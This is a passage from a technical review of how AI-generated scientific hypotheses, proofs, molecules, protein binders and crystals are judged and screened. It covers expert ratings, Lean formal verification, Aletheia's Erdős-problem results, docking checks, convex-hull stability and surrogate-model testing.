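Bao and colleagues tested that judgement on a larger scale than anyone had before. They collected 121,640 preprints, papers posted before peer review, in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the question and background from each preprint but left out the authors' hypotheses. The 26 models then proposed answers, and the researchers sent each preprint's authors five AI hypotheses about their own work.

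Preprint authors rated each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. These scientists knew the subject unusually well, and nearly all confirmed that the extracted question was accurate. Only about one scientist replied for every 18 preprints. Those who replied resembled the rest in age, citations, output and previous use of AI, but may have differed in their attitude to it.

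The researchers then gave three language models the same instructions and rating scale. The models' scores had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any measure, so the best model accounted for about 12% (0.35 squared) of the variation in the scientists' scores. The models gave most ideas a score slightly above the middle of the scale, and asking them to use extreme scores made little difference.

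Bao and colleagues also trained the model Qwen3-14B on the scientists' ratings. The table shows how often it and other methods picked whichever of two ideas the scientist had rated higher. Guessing would be right half the time. A reward model is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

| Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
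| o4-mini Deep Research, scoring each idea separately | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Model trained on the ratings, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Model trained on the ratings, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The researchers calculated that two reviewers of conference papers prefer the same paper in a pair 61% of the time. The trained model scores higher, though judging full papers is a different task from judging short hypotheses. The researchers say existing automated judges fall short of 61%, but the one in the third row of the table comes very close. They object to direct comparison because the answers change when someone rewords the question. A team could at least test for that by asking twice, with the ideas in the opposite order the second time, and discarding pairs for which the answers conflict.

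Even the trained model misorders roughly one pair in three. Its ranking may be good enough to decide which of 108 ideas a person reads first, but it is a poor reason to discard any unread.

Other studies have mixed results. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that language models' paper reviews focus on technical validity and give less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that in one AI research setting, a model's verdicts matched the experts' consensus more closely than a typical individual expert's did. These results are compatible because a consensus averages out personal taste, whereas each scientist in the study by Bao and colleagues rated alone, so part of the weak correlation must come from the scientists.

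Scientists rated AI-generated ideas that resembled their own hypothesis as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. Some of this may reflect knowledge rather than bias, because the scientists had usually just tested their own hypothesis and knew how it had turned out. They were also more willing to adopt such ideas, even after the researchers controlled for all three ratings, and that preference is harder to justify.

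The scientists' willingness to adopt an idea depended most on how probable they thought it was. Each additional point for probability raised their willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The emphasis on probability was strongest in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment is expensive. More frequently cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, particularly in social science, although they did not rate the ideas' quality any lower.

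Presentation also affects reviewers' judgments. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts voted between pairs of AI proposals, and their overall verdicts closely followed how specific each proposal was. When two systems ranked nearly equal, the longer proposal won 53% to 59% of the time. A review panel can reduce these effects by cutting proposals to the same length, hiding who or what wrote them, and including at least one person who has no hypothesis of their own on the question.

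Because all 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, the ratings are weak evidence of how good AI ideas are now. More importantly, nobody ran the experiments, so the study measures only what scientists think of the ideas. A model trained on those ratings learns to predict scientists' opinions, including their preference for familiar ideas.

### Whether good ratings survive the experiment

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether ideas that look good lead to good research. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 language technology researchers; 24 of the ideas came from an AI system and 19 from human experts. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The table gives the change in average score, on a ten-point scale, from proposal to finished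 project.

| | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored higher on effectiveness than the human ideas, 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, but this difference is not statistically significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, not that the human ideas were better. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) attributes the drop both to the ideas and to how people judge proposals, since reviewers have to guess how an experiment will turn out. The study's sample is small and covers one field in which experiments are cheap, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 system.

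*HindSight* (2026) evaluates AI-generated ideas without experiments by checking whether they resemble papers that appeared later. Among 200 ideas, those that a language model rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper, with a correlation of −0.29. The paper concludes that automated judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. The correlation could also arise because truly original ideas are less likely to resemble later work, in which case the test gives low scores to some of the ideas that researchers most want to find.

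Some evidence points in the other direction. *The Alien Space of Science* put 40 ideas from four methods through an automated research system that ran small experiments and wrote reports, and the ideas from its own method were still preferred afterwards. But language models did the judging at that scale, and the automated system changed some of the ideas along the way. Only two of the ten ideas from Claude were originally about models' inner workings, but eight of the ten resulting reports were.

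*IdeaScientist* points out that an experiment's result depends on the skill of the person who runs it as well as on the idea. When only one researcher tests each idea, as in the study by Si and colleagues, a poorly run experiment can make a good idea look bad. Random assignment spreads this problem evenly between AI and human ideas, but it doesn't correct the result for any single idea. For a team choosing what to test, a high rating is therefore a reason to run a small pilot before committing to a full project.

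### When a review on paper can settle a claim

A review can settle some claims. An earlier publication of the same hypothesis disproves a claim that it is new, and a single counterexample disproves a general mathematical statement. A proof assistant can confirm that a formal proof of such a statement is correct.

A person still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses this for Lean, the most widely used proof assistant in this work. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) gives a toy example in which a library of definitions uses the name "IsPrime" only for prime numbers greater than 3. Lean will then accept a proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who takes "IsPrime" to mean any prime will wrongly conclude that this also holds for 2 and 3.

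*Lean Atlas* (2026) lists the usual ways a formal statement departs from its intended meaning. A definition may not match, an assumption may be missing or superfluous, or the statement may express a different goal. Phrases such as "for every" and "there exists" may cover the wrong range. Lean's conventions can also mislead. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, because they cannot be negative.

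AI systems do not reliably find these errors in their own work. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes building a Lean library for statistical learning theory, reports three false statements that had survived several rounds of checking by an AI. The agent could not complete the proofs and kept proposing larger rewrites until a person constructed counterexamples to the statements. The paper recommends that people review every statement before anyone attempts a proof, and that they suspect the statement when a proof cannot be completed.

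*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes how to organize such a review. The project kept the final statements separate from the proofs and recorded each statement's mathematical source, any corrections and the intended level of generality beside it. A reviewer could compare the formal statement with the source without reading the agent's proof. This works for one theorem but is hard to extend to a release like the 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, that OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* argues that readers cannot reasonably be expected to reconstruct every definition in such collections.

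The most detailed record of what happens without formal proofs comes from Aletheia. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave it all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's database then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own answers in ordinary language and discarded those that failed, and mathematicians graded the rest.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that passed its own check | 212 |
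| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, in whole or in part | 4 |

All 200 graded answers had passed the AI's own check, but 137 were wrong. Joseph Myers, writing in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), pointed out that formal proofs could help an AI separate the flawed answers from the correct ones. Relying on such proofs would severely restrict the system for now, because mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into Lean.

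The other 50 correct answers solved problems that Erdős did not mean to pose, so formal proof would not have helped. The Decoder describes this as the AI choosing the easiest reading of each question. Feng and colleagues mostly blame ambiguous terms, since nobody had told Aletheia which definitions the database used. If they are right, supplying the definitions with each problem would prevent many of these errors, but not all, because in a few cases the database or Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

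The graders also disagreed about correctness. Five mathematicians read the original answer to problem 1051, the most interesting of the four that seemed new. Four accepted it, and the fifth thought that one step lacked a proper justification. They discussed it but could not agree, so the paper uses an answer from another run.

Working out what each problem meant, and whether anyone had already solved it, took longer than checking the mathematics. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the team searched further and outside experts wrote in. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey updated that September, still lists five. The team's own experts judged that none of the four was enough for a research paper on its own, although people and AI later extended the solution to problem 1051 into a paper.

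Aletheia did better on questions that people had already checked. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of the ten First Proof problems. The mathematicians who set these unpublished problems had already solved them, so they knew what each question meant and that there was no published solution to copy.

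## Screening generated molecules, proteins and materials by computer

Research teams use computer filters to discard most generated molecules, proteins and crystals before making any in the laboratory. They usually run the fastest filters first and save slow calculations for the candidates that remain.

A filter can pass bad candidates or reject good ones. Precision is the share of passed candidates that are good, and recall is the share of good candidates that pass. The hit rate, the share of tested candidates that meet a stated experimental criterion, estimates precision. Estimating recall requires the laboratory to test some of the rejected candidates as well.

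### Small molecules

Most small-molecule drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. After a generator proposes a molecule, which chemists call a ligand, a docking program predicts its pose, the position and shape it takes in the pocket.

The first filter is chemical validity. A molecule with five bonds on one carbon atom fails, and standard chemistry software can detect this almost instantly. The next filter removes physically impossible poses. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) provides a widely used set of checks for this. The table gives the main ones, with distances in ångströms (1 Å is 0.1 nanometres).

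| What the program checks | Examples of the limits |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | The pose has the same atoms, bonds and left- or right-handedness as the intended molecule |
| Shape of the molecule | Bonds and angles are no more than 25% outside their normal range; atoms in aromatic rings lie within 0.25 Å of a flat plane; the energy is at most 100 times the average for 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule |
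| Fit in the protein | No two atoms are closer than 75% of the sum of their radii; at most 7.5% of the ligand's volume overlaps the protein |

These limits are loose. Buttenschoen and colleagues set them so that nearly every experimentally measured structure in their two test sets would pass, and their energy limit is 100, compared with 7 in earlier work. Failing is therefore strong evidence against a pose, but passing shows only that the pose is not absurd.

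The checks changed the ranking of docking programs in 2023. Developers usually count a pose as correct if its atoms are within 2 Å of their measured positions, using a root-mean-square average. By that standard, DiffDock, a deep-learning program, got 72% of an older test set right, and Gold, a conventional program, got 67%. When poses also had to pass the checks, DiffDock fell to 47% and Gold to 64%. On 308 newer structures that none of the deep-learning programs had trained on, DiffDock met both criteria for 12% and Gold for 55%. A short physics calculation that moved atoms to lower-energy positions repaired many of the impossible poses, so a failed check is sometimes a reason to correct a pose rather than discard the molecule.

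Deep learning has since improved a great deal. Co-folding models such as AlphaFold3 predict the protein and its ligand together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold3's success rate is 80.5% on a later version of the PoseBusters test set, or 93.2% when the user specifies the pocket. *PoseX* (2025) states in its title that AI now beats physics-based approaches at cross-docking, which means docking a ligand into a protein structure measured with a different ligand.

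A chemist cannot tell from these averages which individual poses to trust. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) examined seven co-folding models, with 25 predicted poses for each protein-ligand pair. For about three-quarters of the pairs, the 25 poses were either all correct or all wrong. When the poses were mixed, choosing the one with the highest interface confidence gave a correct pose 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for choosing at random. Agreement among the 25 poses was a better guide, and a score based on it would rank a correct top prediction above an incorrect one about 87% of the time, compared with 76% for the confidence score. The physical checks were still useful, because in 6.2% of cases none of the 25 poses passed them.

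A third filter compares the candidate with the training data. A common measure, Tanimoto similarity, divides the number of chemical fragments that two molecules share by the number found in at least one of them. If each has 40 fragments and they share 30, the similarity is 30/50, or 0.6. A very high value suggests that the molecule is not new, while a very low one suggests that predictions about it are less reliable. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that the accuracy of co-folding models depends strongly on how closely a case resembles their training data.

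A team that compares only the ligands could miss that the protein is out of distribution. In *MIRAGE* (2026), the accuracy of predicted binding strength depended on whether the model had seen related proteins, and ligand similarity made no significant difference.

The last question is whether a chemist can make the molecule. PoseBusters does not address this, and Buttenschoen and colleagues assume that somebody has checked it before docking. Some programs estimate difficulty from how unusual and complicated a molecule's fragments are. Others work backwards from the molecule, one reaction at a time, until they reach compounds a supplier sells. The second approach is slower but gives the chemist a route to criticize. Route length matters because the yields of the steps multiply, so a ten-step route with an 80% yield at each step would deliver about 11% of the theoretical amount.

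The docking results above concern ligands already known to bind, so none of them is a hit rate. A correct pose doesn't guarantee strong binding, and a model that predicts poses poorly can still be useful for finding drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* notes that AlphaFold2's protein models gave less accurate ligand poses than measured structures did in retrospective tests. But when researchers searched for new ligands with the models and with measured structures, they found similar numbers of similar quality.

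### Proteins

Many protein designers first use a program such as RFdiffusion to generate a backbone, the path of the protein chain through space. A second program then chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that shape.

The standard filter for a designed protein is to refold it. The team gives the sequence, without the intended shape, to a separate structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 and measures how far the predicted structure is from the design. A design commonly passes if the difference is below 2 Å and the predictor's confidence in the structure is above 70 out of 100. For a binder, a protein meant to attach to a target, the team also checks the predictor's confidence in the interface between the two. One such score, ipAE, is the predictor's estimate, in ångströms, of its error in placing one protein relative to the other. Another, ipTM, runs from 0 to 1, and higher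 is better. Calibration is how well these scores match measured accuracy.

The pass rate depends heavily on the chosen limits. *AlphaDesign*, which describes a design method built on AlphaFold, reports that 39.1% of its 50-amino-acid binders met the usual standard of 2 Å and a confidence of 70. Only 6% met a stricter standard that required a difference below 1 Å and ipAE below 10 Å. A team should therefore fix its limits before generating designs, as with any other acceptance criterion.

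*Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* examined binders already tested in the laboratory to see which scores had predicted success. The best predictor was ipSAE, another interface score, and designs scoring above 0.85 did best. Because the researchers chose this cut-off after seeing the results, it needs testing on new designs. They also found that RFdiffusion's designs contained more alanine than those from BindCraft, another program. Alanine has a small side chain, and the researchers think too much of it leaves a poorly packed surface that binds weakly. These designs had passed the recommended computer filters, but counting their alanines would have flagged them.

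The Bits to Binders competition provides one of the largest experimental counts of how many AI-generated designs work. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes how teams from 42 countries submitted 12,000 binders for CD20, a protein on the surface of certain immune cells. The organizers put the designs into CAR-T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack a chosen target, and grew the cells together. They counted a design as a hit if its cells became significantly more common specifically in response to CD20. Of the 12,000 designs, 707 (5.9%) were hits, and the teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%. A filter based on features that the successful designs shared would have nearly doubled the success rate, but the researchers again derived it after seeing the results.

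*BoltzGen* reports a much smaller experiment with a newer design model. Laboratories tested at most 15 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against each of nine targets unlike any protein with a known bound structure. They found a nanomolar binder, which attaches strongly even at very low concentrations, for six of the nine targets (66%). If they tested 15 designs for every target and found only one binder for each successful target, the hit rate per design would be 4.4% (6 of 135).

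Testing only 15 designs per target is a big change from earlier practice. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, an early test of AlphaFold2 as a filter, started with about two million designs per target and selected about 20,000 for laboratory testing.

### Crystals and the convex hull

A new crystal must at least not break down into something more stable. Its formation energy, in electronvolts (eV) per atom, compares it with the pure elements, and a negative value means it is more stable than they are. But it could still break down into other compounds of the same elements, so its energy must also be compared with those of all the known ones. The convex hull is the boundary formed by the lowest energies at each composition, including those of mixtures of compounds.

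Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.40 eV per atom, and a generator proposes A₃B. Four atoms of A₃B could separate into two atoms of pure A, with a formation energy of zero, and one unit of AB, which has two atoms at −0.40 eV each. This mixture averages −0.20 eV per atom. If the candidate has a formation energy of −0.17 eV per atom, it is 0.03 above the hull and would tend to break down, even though its formation energy is negative. If its formation energy is −0.25, it is 0.05 below the old hull and would become part of a new one.

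Older screens often skipped this comparison. *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* (2025) describes CubicGAN, an early generator that produced 10 million candidates. About 109,000 of them passed checks for a valid file, a unique composition, balanced charges and a negative formation energy. The A₃B candidate at −0.17 would have passed the energy check.

*LeMat-GenBench* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 generators against a hull built from about five million known and calculated structures. The table shows two of them and a simple baseline. The baseline puts random elements into known crystal patterns and keeps the structures that a learned model predicts to be within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. Each of the three supplied 2,500 structures. In the last two columns, "stable" means on or below the hull, and "nearly stable" means up to 0.1 eV per atom above it.

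| Method | Valid | Also unique | Also new | New and stable | New and nearly stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 95.7% | 95.1% | 70.5% | 0.1% (2 crystals) | 15.8% |
| PLaID++ | 96.0% | 77.8% | 24.2% | 0.9% (22 crystals) | 7.8% |
| Random elements in known patterns | 97.0% | 97.0% | 94.5% | 0.1% (3 crystals) | 14.1% |

Under the strict definition of stability, no more than 1% of any generator's output passed all the filters. MatterGen's lead over the baseline is small, but the baseline had the advantage of already being screened for stability. Betala and colleagues scored the structures without first letting them settle into their lowest-energy shape, which they acknowledge probably makes the stability results look worse.

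The strict definition also rejects most crystals that people have made. In the same benchmark, only 2.2% of a sample of experimentally known crystals counted as stable, and another 63.2% as nearly stable. A screen for materials to synthesize therefore needs to accept some materials above the hull, but the cutoff strongly affects how many candidates pass. *Generative AI for Crystal Structures* also describes a search for one-dimensional materials that counted anything within 0.2 eV per atom of the hull as stable, and 1,008 of its 1,895 candidates qualified.

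### How a small average error passes unstable crystals

Teams often estimate hull distances with a surrogate model before they run density functional theory (DFT) calculations. The surrogate's average error is a surprisingly poor predictor of how well it will filter candidates.

In an invented set of 1,000 crystals, 150 are stable and 850 are unstable. Of the stable crystals, 100 are 0.05 eV per atom below the hull and 50 are 0.01 below it. Of the unstable ones, 400 are 0.02 above the hull and 450 are 0.20 above it. The surrogate's energy predictions are always wrong by 0.03, too high as often as too low, and the filter passes every crystal predicted to be on or below the hull.

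| | Truly stable | Truly unstable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 125 | 200 | 325 |
| Rejected | 25 | 650 | 675 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Precision is 125/325, or 38%, and recall is 125/150, or 83%. All 200 unstable crystals that passed came from the group 0.02 above the hull, where an error of 0.03 in the wrong direction is enough to make a crystal pass. If all 850 unstable crystals had been 0.20 above the hull, none would have passed, and precision would have been 100% with the same average error.

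*Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this problem. Its test set contains 215,488 crystals, of which 32,942 (15%) are stable according to DFT. A model is given each crystal's structure before the atoms have settled and must predict where the settled crystal will lie relative to the hull. The table combines results from the paper with those of the model ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard in November 2026. The last recall figure is calculated from that model's published precision and F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

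| Model | Average error (eV per atom) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGCNN | 0.138 | 44% | 61% |
| CGCNN+P | 0.113 | 39% | 69% |
| CHGNet | 0.063 | 51% | 76% |
| eqV2 S DeNS | 0.036 | 77% | 86% |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 0.017 | 93% | 94% |

CGCNN+P has a smaller average error than CGCNN but lower precision, because more of its predictions fall close to the hull. Even with an error of only 0.063, CHGNet passes roughly 23,600 unstable crystals, nearly half of all the crystals it passes. Riebesell and colleagues use the term "triangle of peril" for the region where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull.

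The best models since then pass far fewer unstable crystals. The leader in November 2026 would pass about 2,300, a tenth of CHGNet's number. Its developers trained it on about 6.6 million structures, compared with 146,000 for CHGNet. The extra data doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the highest-ranked model trained on the smaller set has a precision of 86%.

A team with a limited budget can also avoid many false passes by testing the most promising crystals first. Among the 10,000 crystals that eqV2 S DeNS ranked as most stable, about 97% were stable, compared with 77% of all those it passed. However, those 10,000 include only about 30% of the stable crystals.

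The scores in the table measure agreement with DFT, not with laboratory results. They also count a crystal as stable if it lies on or below the 2022 hull of the Materials Project, a public database. Many of the crystals that pass this test would fail it if the others that pass were added to the hull. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that the hull always comes from DFT energies, so if a model consistently underestimates the energy of one element, the error does not cancel out. Betala and colleagues instead use the same learned model for both the candidates and the hull. The first approach suits a model that filters candidates before DFT, and the second suits a model that replaces DFT altogether.

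### Duplicates, disorder and synthesis

Generators often produce the same crystal more than once, or reproduce a known one with its atoms listed differently. Software can detect these duplicates by comparing atomic arrangements within a tolerance. However, a "new" crystal is only one that is absent from the reference database, and Betala and colleagues found that using a smaller database can make generators look much more original than they are.

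*Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) proposes a stricter test of novelty. The test takes similar crystals from the training data, swaps in the candidate's elements and relaxes the structure. If the result matches the candidate, a chemist could have found the candidate by ordinary substitution, without a generative model.

Atomic disorder can make both tests misleading. In many crystals, two elements randomly occupy the same set of positions. DFT calculations usually describe a small repeating block with one element assigned to each position, so a known disordered material can reappear as an apparently new ordered one. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) gives an example from MatterGen, whose developers presented a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen as experimental validation. A later analysis argued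 that the compound belongs to a known family of disordered materials. MatterGen's workflow already included a check for disorder, so disorder is evidently hard to detect automatically.

A crystal can pass all these filters and still be impossible to make. The hull describes energies at absolute zero, but a furnace is hot, and a reaction may stop before it reaches the most stable product. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, point out that the 21 forms of silica the Materials Project lists within 0.01 eV of the hull do not include cristobalite, one of the most common forms.

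One team trained a model to predict from a crystal's composition and structure whether chemists can make it. They compared the model with a rule that accepts any crystal whose energy is within 0.05 eV per atom of the convex hull. The rule had a precision of 53% and a recall of 80%, while the model had 76% and 82%. Both precision figures are probably too low, because the test counted every compound not yet made as impossible to make. The team then applied the model to three databases of calculated structures, including Google DeepMind's GNoME.

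| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Structures in the databases | 4.4 million |
| Predicted to be synthesizable | 1.3 million |
| Ranked highly, without platinum-group elements | About 15,000 |
| Non-toxic oxides | About 500 |
| After a search for earlier syntheses and an expert review | 80 |
| Attempted | 24 |
| Measured | 16 |
| Matched the intended structure | 7 |

A sample counted as a hit if its X-ray diffraction pattern, which depends on how its atoms are arranged, showed the target structure. The paper gives the success rate as 7 of 16, or 44%. Eight other samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be measured, so the rate across all 24 attempts was 29%.

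Most of the hits were not discoveries. Several matched or closely resembled structures already in a database, and another had appeared in a paper without a full structure file. The one completely new structure made up only 3.3% of its sample. The authors, four of whom work at the Paris company Altrove, acknowledge that their search for earlier syntheses needs improvement. The synthesis results are still encouraging compared with those of a preliminary trial, in which the team used a model that considered only composition and made none of the nine candidates it attempted.

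*Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) recommends adding a synthesis filter after generation, to reduce the number of "paper crystals" that reach the laboratory.

### Why hit rates cannot be compared

The table puts the experimental counts side by side. RagC is a human protein, and peptides are short protein chains.

| Experiment | Result | What counted as a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to Binders | 707 of 12,000 designs (5.9%) | Cells carrying the design multiplied in response to CD20 |
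| BoltzGen, nanobodies | 6 of 9 targets (66%) | At least one nanomolar binder among 15 or fewer designs |
| BoltzGen, peptides for RagC | 7 of 29 designs (24%) | Binding, with the best at 3.5 micromolar |
| Prein and colleagues | 7 of 24 attempts (29%) | X-ray pattern showed the intended structure |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods because the criteria for a hit differ, even within BoltzGen. The best RagC peptide binds at 3.5 micromolar (3,500 nanomolar), so none of the seven would likely count as a hit in the nanobody experiment. The denominators also differ, since one row counts targets and another includes samples that nobody could measure. Laboratory tests vary in sensitivity too, so the same design could pass one and fail another.

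Some targets are also much harder than others. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* gives success rates for BindCraft of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used the program without adjustments and found peptides that bind the cancer protein MDM2 and one site on another protein, WDR5, but detected no binding among its peptides for PD-1/PD-L1, a pair of proteins that restrain the immune system. Testing only the first two targets would have made the method look much better.

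The fairest comparison in the table is between the teams in Bits to Binders, because they all had the same target and test. But the winner's 38.4% does not predict how it will do on its next target. To find out whether a new filter helps, a team should test designs chosen with and without it against the same target in the same experiment.

### When the filter shares the generator's errors

The main weakness of computer screening is that the generator and the filter often learn from the same data. If both learn the same error about what makes a good candidate, the generator will keep producing bad candidates that the filter passes.

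A second filter can't catch mistakes it shares with the first, just as repeating an assay can't correct a flaw in the assay. Suppose a filter passes 80 of 100 real binders and 90 of 900 non-binders, so 47% of the candidates that pass are real binders. A second filter with the same error rates would raise that share to 88% if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's, but would leave it at 47% if it made all the same mistakes.

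Some protein design programs use the same model to design proteins and to help check them. BindCraft adjusts its designs to raise AlphaFold2's confidence score, then uses AlphaFold2 as part of the check. *AlphaDesign* also uses AlphaFold for both steps. Such a search can find sequences that score highly because AlphaFold2's predictions for them are wrong. BindCraft's laboratory successes show that the check has some value, but a high AlphaFold2 score is weaker evidence for a design optimized for that score than for one made without it.

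In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) present direct evidence that co-folding models have learned something other than physics. They altered proteins and ligands in chemically plausible ways and compared the models' predictions with the results expected from physical principles. They found notable discrepancies and suspect overfitting, meaning that the models learned particular examples too closely. A model that has memorised where ligands usually sit in a familiar pocket may predict that a new ligand binds there when it would not. Agreement among repeated predictions, the measure Broster and colleagues recommend, does not remove this risk, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer 25 times.

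For crystals, generators and surrogates often share training data from the Materials Project. All 12 generators in *LeMat-GenBench* were trained on a subset of it, as were many of the surrogates used to judge stability. Riebesell and colleagues suspect that its unusually high share of stable materials leads surrogates to predict energies that are too low, which would make unstable crystals appear stable. But they found that the leading surrogates were all wrong together in only 4% of cases, so combining several can help. Combining them cannot reveal errors in DFT, though, because all of them were trained on DFT energies.

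A filter can catch mistakes that the other filters share if it relies on different information. Another neural network trained on the same structures may add little. The PoseBusters rules are more independent because they come from general chemistry and geometry rather than from a docking model's training data. For proteins, a team can add Rosetta, which estimates energies largely from physical terms, or a simple check for excess alanine. For crystals, it can run DFT on the candidates that pass the earlier filters and calculate their vibrations, which show whether a small disturbance would make a structure change into a different one. An expert who knows the furnace can also reject compounds that a stability model would pass, as happened before Prein and colleagues chose their 80 targets.

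A team can measure how much a second filter adds by applying it to candidates that the laboratory has already tested. The team counts how many of the first filter's false passes the second rejects, and how many real hits it loses. To learn what both filters miss, the team also has to send some randomly chosen rejects to the laboratory. If 2% of rejects would have worked, a sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one that works.

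## Testing a surrogate model against the simulator it replaces

A surrogate used to screen crystals needs only to discard most of the bad ones, because a slower calculation checks the rest. But many teams want a surrogate to replace the slower calculation. They need to know how closely the two agree, under what conditions, and whether the surrogate saves time overall. Comparing the surrogate with the simulator is called verification, and it doesn't show whether the simulator itself matches reality.

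A sensible order is to define the range of inputs, split the data, compare the surrogate with a strong conventional solver, check its output against physical laws, run it for long periods, and finally test it outside its training range.

### What carries over from conventional simulation

Most simulators of physical systems solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure or temperature vary in space and time. The program divides space into a grid and time into short steps, then solves an approximate version of the equations. To verify such a program, engineers invent a solution, work out which inputs would produce it, and check that the program recovers it. They also check how quickly the error shrinks as they refine the grid. With a second-order method, halving the grid spacing should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the code may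 contain a bug, or a feature of the problem, such as a shock wave, may be slowing the improvement.

Jakeman and colleagues argue that simple problems with known answers are just as useful for testing learned models. In *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields*, Sandberg, Dusson and Lam (2026) apply this idea to models that predict the forces between atoms. They trained several models on forces from simple textbook formulas, so they knew the right answer for any arrangement of atoms. The MACE model reproduced the formulas most accurately but required significant computation.

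Most neural networks have no good equivalent of grid refinement. Theory predicts how fast the error should fall for a few kinds of learned model, such as Gaussian processes, but rarely for a neural network, and training can get stuck at a mediocre solution. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) trained a neural operator, a network that maps one whole field to another, to predict the pressure of a fluid seeping through porous rock.

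| Training simulations | Average error on test cases |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.92% |
| 2,000 | 0.68% |
| 4,000 | 0.56% |
| 8,000 | 0.49% |

The first doubling of the data cut the error by 26% and the last by only 12%. A much larger network trained on all 8,000 simulations still had an error of 0.47%. A conventional solver can reach a much lower error on a finer grid.

Jakeman and colleagues recommend retraining the model with different random starting values and different samples of the training data, then measuring how much the error varies. If five training runs give errors of 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.5% and 2.1%, reporting only the best run would hide an unreliable training procedure. They also suggest generating artificial data from a randomly chosen version of the model and training a fresh copy on them. The fresh copy is capable of matching these data, so a large error points to a fault in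 the code or the training.

### Defining the range and splitting the data

The team should record the range of each input in the training data and which combinations of inputs the data include. A glacier surrogate's training data may include both thick ice and slippery rock, but never thick ice on slippery rock. The data can also have gaps within the range because, as Jakeman and colleagues note, some simulations crash or become unstable for certain inputs. The surrogate will still give an answer for those inputs.

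The next task is to hold out test data, and a random split is often the wrong way to do it. Huang and Stuart also trained a neural operator to predict a swirling two-dimensional flow one unit of time ahead. They simulated 200 flows for 50 time units each, which gave about 10,000 pairs of before and after states. If a team randomly set aside 20% of such pairs for testing, the chance that both neighbours of a test pair were also set aside would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of test pairs would have at least one immediate neighbour from the same flow in the training data, so the model could score well by memorizing those neighbours. Huang and Stuart avoided this by testing on separate flows.

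A team should hold out whole groups of related cases. For flows, a group is one complete simulation. For car bodies, it might be all variants of one design, and for materials, all compounds of one chemical family. A weather team should hold out whole years, because weather changes gradually from day to day.

Splitting the data carefully doesn't help if the model's developers have already trained it on the team's test cases. *MLIP Arena* (2025) lists data leakage among the faults of existing benchmarks for learned force fields, along with overreliance on error scores. If the team bought or downloaded the model, the safest test set is simulations that the team runs after the model's release.

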